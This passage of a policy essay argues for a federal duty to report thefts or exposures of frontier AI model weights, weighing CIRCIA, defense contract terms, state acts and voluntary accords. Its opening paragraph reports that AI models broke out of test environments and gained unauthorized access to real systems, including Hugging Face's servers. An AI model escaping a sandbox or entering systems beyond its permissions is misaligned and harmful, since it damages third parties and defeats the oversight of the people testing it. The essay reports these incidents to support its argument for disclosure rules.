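The best evidence that disclosure helps other companies comes from the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI revealed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered Hugging Face's servers, as Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing* describes. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found that some of its models had also gained unauthorized access to real systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Without OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic might have looked much later or not at all.

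Thefts of weights could work the same way. An intruder who finds a weakness in one host's control software may use it against every developer on that host, and developers often store copies with more than one cloud. A warning that describes the method would let other developers and hosts search their logs before the logs are deleted.

However, OpenAI's announcement was public. If a host reports a theft in confidence and the agency doesn't share the report, other developers learn nothing. A new duty would therefore have to require the agency to pass on technical warnings, with the victim's name removed where possible.

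It is also unclear whether the law played any part in OpenAI's disclosure. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the EU's AI Act made the incident reportable but may not cover future ones. Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, found that the FBI would not comment and that others called for more transparency. A company that announces its own incident also chooses how much to reveal.

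### Too many reports

Companies objected that CISA's proposed critical infrastructure rule would flood the agency with minor reports, and a duty to report exposed weights could have the same problem. If that duty covered any unauthorized access, a host might have to report that an employee had opened the wrong folder and closed it again.

The number of reports should still be manageable, because few companies train frontier models and few clouds store them. If 20 hosts each reported one suspected exposure a month, CISA would receive 240 reports a year. In comparison, CISA expected its 2024 proposal to produce about 210,000 reports by the end of 2033. The law could reduce the number further by exempting published weights and any mistake by a company's own staff that the company has contained.

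Duplicate filings are harder to avoid. The Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal cyber reporting requirements in force in 2023. In version A of the example case, the host already reports to the Defense Department and to CISA, and another form would take time from the people trying to find the intruder. Since the facts are largely the same, Congress could let the host send the new recipient a copy of an existing report. A law for weights could allow this without the agreement between agencies that CISA's proposal requires.

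### A collection worth stealing

Companies also complained to CISA about how much sensitive information victims would have to hand over. For weights, this is the most serious objection, because a government file showing which models thieves had reached, how they got in and where the remaining copies were would be extremely useful to other thieves.

Intruders break into government systems too. In January 2024 they entered a CISA system that held security plans for chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that the intruders had taken data, but that June it warned the affected companies that the intruders might have seen it.

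A first report about weights does not need that much detail. It could give the model's name, the time, the suspected method and the destination of the copy, and leave out the model's design and the location of other copies. Investigators could ask for the rest by telephone or examine it on the company's premises. Some risk would remain, but the agency would hold much less information than DoD can demand under its clauses.

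### What companies promised in 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control. Companies monitor their models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor also checks it, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

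None of these reports has to go to the government, a customer or another developer. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the first layer's controls, which cover models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". They concern what a company's own model does to others, not theft of the model. Amazon and Microsoft, which run two of the largest clouds for other companies' models, did not sign.

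Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also praised working with the companies rather than regulating them. But the signatories left open the possibility of making the measures law later.

The Paris Call of November 9 is closer to the subject. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including France, the United Kingdom, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Hugging Face. The signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information on serious cyber incidents, failures to control AI and other early signs of serious harm, whether between companies and governments, among governments or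 among AI companies.

A theft of frontier weights would fit the phrase "serious cyber" incidents, though the Paris Call does not mention stolen weights. It also sets no reporting deadline, names no recipient for reports and commits the signatories only to *exploring* whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The French group CeSIA said the call lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*), which is fair at least on reporting. Developers also promised to be able to shut down models "within their control", but that would not cover a stolen copy.

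The large hosts have also agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities specific to frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, announced this agreement among its member companies in March 2025. Sharing of this kind could spread a warning faster than a government agency would. But a developer outside the Forum might not receive the warning, and a host might prefer not to disclose an embarrassing breach.

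The main weakness of voluntary sharing is that companies decide how far it goes. In September a coalition of advocacy groups made this point about voluntary commitments in a letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition asked for binding federal standards and independent audits, but not for a duty to report stolen weights.

### What Washington has tried or proposed

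President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to require companies developing the most powerful models to report regularly on who owned and possessed the weights and how they were protected (GovInfo). The order did not specifically require companies to report stolen weights, but a company reporting who possessed them would have found it hard to omit a theft. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office (CGTN, 2026).

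Several later proposals mention weights or something close to them:

- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a federal testing programme for advanced models. Developers could have to hand over model weights on request. The bill treats weights as something for the government to examine, and a theft would not by itself require a notice.
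- Office of Rep. Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from June, starts its definition of an AI model with its set of parameters. A reporting duty that used this definition would clearly cover weights.
- A House bill of June 25, 2026 would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). A theft puts those capabilities in new hands without changing them, so a developer that had already reported them might have nothing to add.

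*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft of a broader bill that Senate negotiators were working on in September. The draft would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but blocking a release would not stop someone who already has a copy. The draft would also override state AI laws, possibly including the three that mention stolen weights. Unless it contained its own reporting duty, it could leave the government with fewer reports than before. In their letter, the advocacy groups asked Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

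If Congress does not preempt state law, California could make exposure alone reportable by deleting the injury requirement from SB 53. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the California, New York and Illinois acts. All three combine transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so New York and Illinois could easily copy the change. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements its law will affect AI governance across the country and abroad. But a state amendment would not cover cloud hosts unless it also changed who must report.

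### Defense terms or an addition to CIRCIA

Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, the annual law that sets military policy, directs DoD to develop a security framework for the AI it buys. The framework covers a trained model's weights, which are its numerical parameters, and theft is one of the risks it must address. The section does not set a deadline for reporting a theft, but DoD could add one when it writes the framework into its contracts.

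Changing DoD's contract terms would be the quickest way to create a reporting duty that explicitly covers weights. DoD could require the host to notify both DoD and the developer, which neither of its existing clauses clearly requires. But the terms would apply only to companies that sell AI to the military, and they probably wouldn't cover the theft of the same model from a commercial cloud region.

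CIRCIA reaches many more companies. CISA could add stolen model weights to its examples of reportable incidents when it issues the final rule. Alternatively, Congress could amend the law to make any exposure of frontier weights reportable, whether or not the loss was "substantial". Companies would get the confidentiality and legal protections that CISA proposed for other reports. CIRCIA's weaknesses would remain, including the lack of a fine and of any requirement to tell the developer.

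| Design | Who would report | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New federal statute | Whoever Congress chooses | Can cover host and developer directly | Needs a new law, which might also override state acts |
| Defense contract terms | Companies that sell AI to DoD | DoD is already developing a framework | Misses most thefts with no military connection |
| Addition to CIRCIA | Covered hosts and developers | Protects the company that reports | Weak enforcement and no notice to the developer |
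| Voluntary sharing | Any company that agrees to | Fast, and needs no legislation | Companies can stay silent |

Adding the duty to CIRCIA looks like the best of these options for the government, if Congress also requires the host to notify the developer. A separate statute could do the same, but it would have to recreate protections that CIRCIA already provides.

### How much proof, and for which models?

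Recent drafts of other rules have moved toward requiring more certainty before a report. FedRAMP dropped the duty to report merely potential harm, and most law firms think the proposed CUI rule no longer covers suspected incidents. For weights, waiting for confirmation is risky because the logs may be gone by then. CIRCIA's "reasonably believes" standard is a sensible compromise because it excludes routine alarms but does not let a host wait indefinitely for proof. A host that turned out to be wrong could withdraw its report.

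The law also needs a way to exclude unimportant models. Developers can apply the state acts' computing threshold fairly easily, but it is a poor measure of danger. A smaller model trained for hacking could do more harm if stolen than a large one that writes advertisements. A cloud host also may not know how much computing went into a model that it only stores. Developers could solve this by telling the host, when they deliver the weights, that the model is covered.

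A threshold based on capabilities would fit the danger better but would cause more arguments. Perhaps the law could start with the computing threshold and let developers or an agency add smaller models that proved dangerous in testing. It could also exempt any model once a more capable one was free to download, as the security commitment in the EU's Code of Practice does.

### Who reports, and to whom?

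If only the developer has to report, as under the state acts, a host can prevent any report by not telling the developer about the exposure. If only the host has to report, the government may learn that a thief took a terabyte of files but not that the files can help someone design a virus.

The host and the developer could each report what they know. The host would notify CISA and the developer at the same time, and the developer would send CISA a short account of the model's dangerous abilities and safeguards. A developer that stores weights in its own data centre would make both reports. If a thief enters a rented account with the developer's stolen password, the developer may notice before the host does, so the duty to notify should fall on whichever company discovers the exposure.

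Reporting only to CISA would save the host time when the investigation is most demanding. But CISA would then have to pass the report on, and it might forget or decide that the theft is unimportant. The law could require CISA to forward reports within a day to the FBI and to every government customer in the affected region. Those customers would then not have to wait for the host to decide whether their data was at risk.

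If such a duty applied to version A of the example case, with 24 hours for the first report, the host would have to notify CISA and the developer by 09:00 on Tuesday, whatever its logs showed about prompts or agency files. CISA would have until 09:00 on Wednesday to tell the DoD office, the civilian agency and the FBI. In version B, the host would have the same deadline but would have to leave details of the defense documents out of its notice to the developer.
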